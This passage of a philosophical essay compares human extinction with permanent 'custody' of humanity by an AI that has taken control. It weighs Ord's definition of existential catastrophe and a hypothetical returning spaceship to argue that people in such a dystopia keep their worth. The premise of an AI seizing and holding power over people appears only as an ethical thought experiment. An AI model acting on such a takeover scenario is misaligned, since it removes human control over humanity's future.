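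Kind custody fits Ord's category less clearly. People would have permanently lost control of their future, and with it much of their potential. But if they were healthy, wrote novels and loved their children, it would be strange to say that their world had little or no value. Someone who cares mostly about welfare might not call it a dystopia, while Habermas or Forst would see a serious wrong in it. The amount of potential people have lost is therefore a poor guide to how badly the AI is treating them.

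Degrading custody, which is plainly a dystopia, raises the opposite problem. Such a future as a whole may have "little or no value", but saying the same of the people living in it would be false on the inner-worth account, and dangerous for the reason Stith gives about calling persons valuable. Ord's definition describes futures and doesn't imply that the people in a bad one matter less. But a reader who learned that extinction and dystopia were both existential catastrophes might conclude that nothing was left to protect once a dystopia was permanent.

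Some arguments against extinction don't apply to dystopia. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener draws on Thomas Aquinas to argue that Christians have reason to reduce existential risks. Riedener thinks the case is clearest when humanity literally goes extinct as a direct result of our own actions, before any non-human intelligence has superseded us.

"Unrecoverable" means something different for extinction than for custody. Once the last human dies, nobody will recover, but people in custody could never be certain of that, because the AI might change its mind after 900 years. They could wrongly believe that their dystopia was unrecoverable, and anyone who killed them because of that belief would end their chance of recovery.

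Suppose that a spaceship left before the AI took over and comes back five hundred years later. If the crew find the Earth empty, they can grieve, look after the graves and perhaps start again, but there is nobody on the planet they owe anything to. If they find people in cages, they should free them if they can. If they can't, they still must not kill them for convenience, laugh at them or treat them as livestock just because the AI does. Humanity's potential might be equally lost in both cases, at least until the ship arrived, even though the crew's duties differ.
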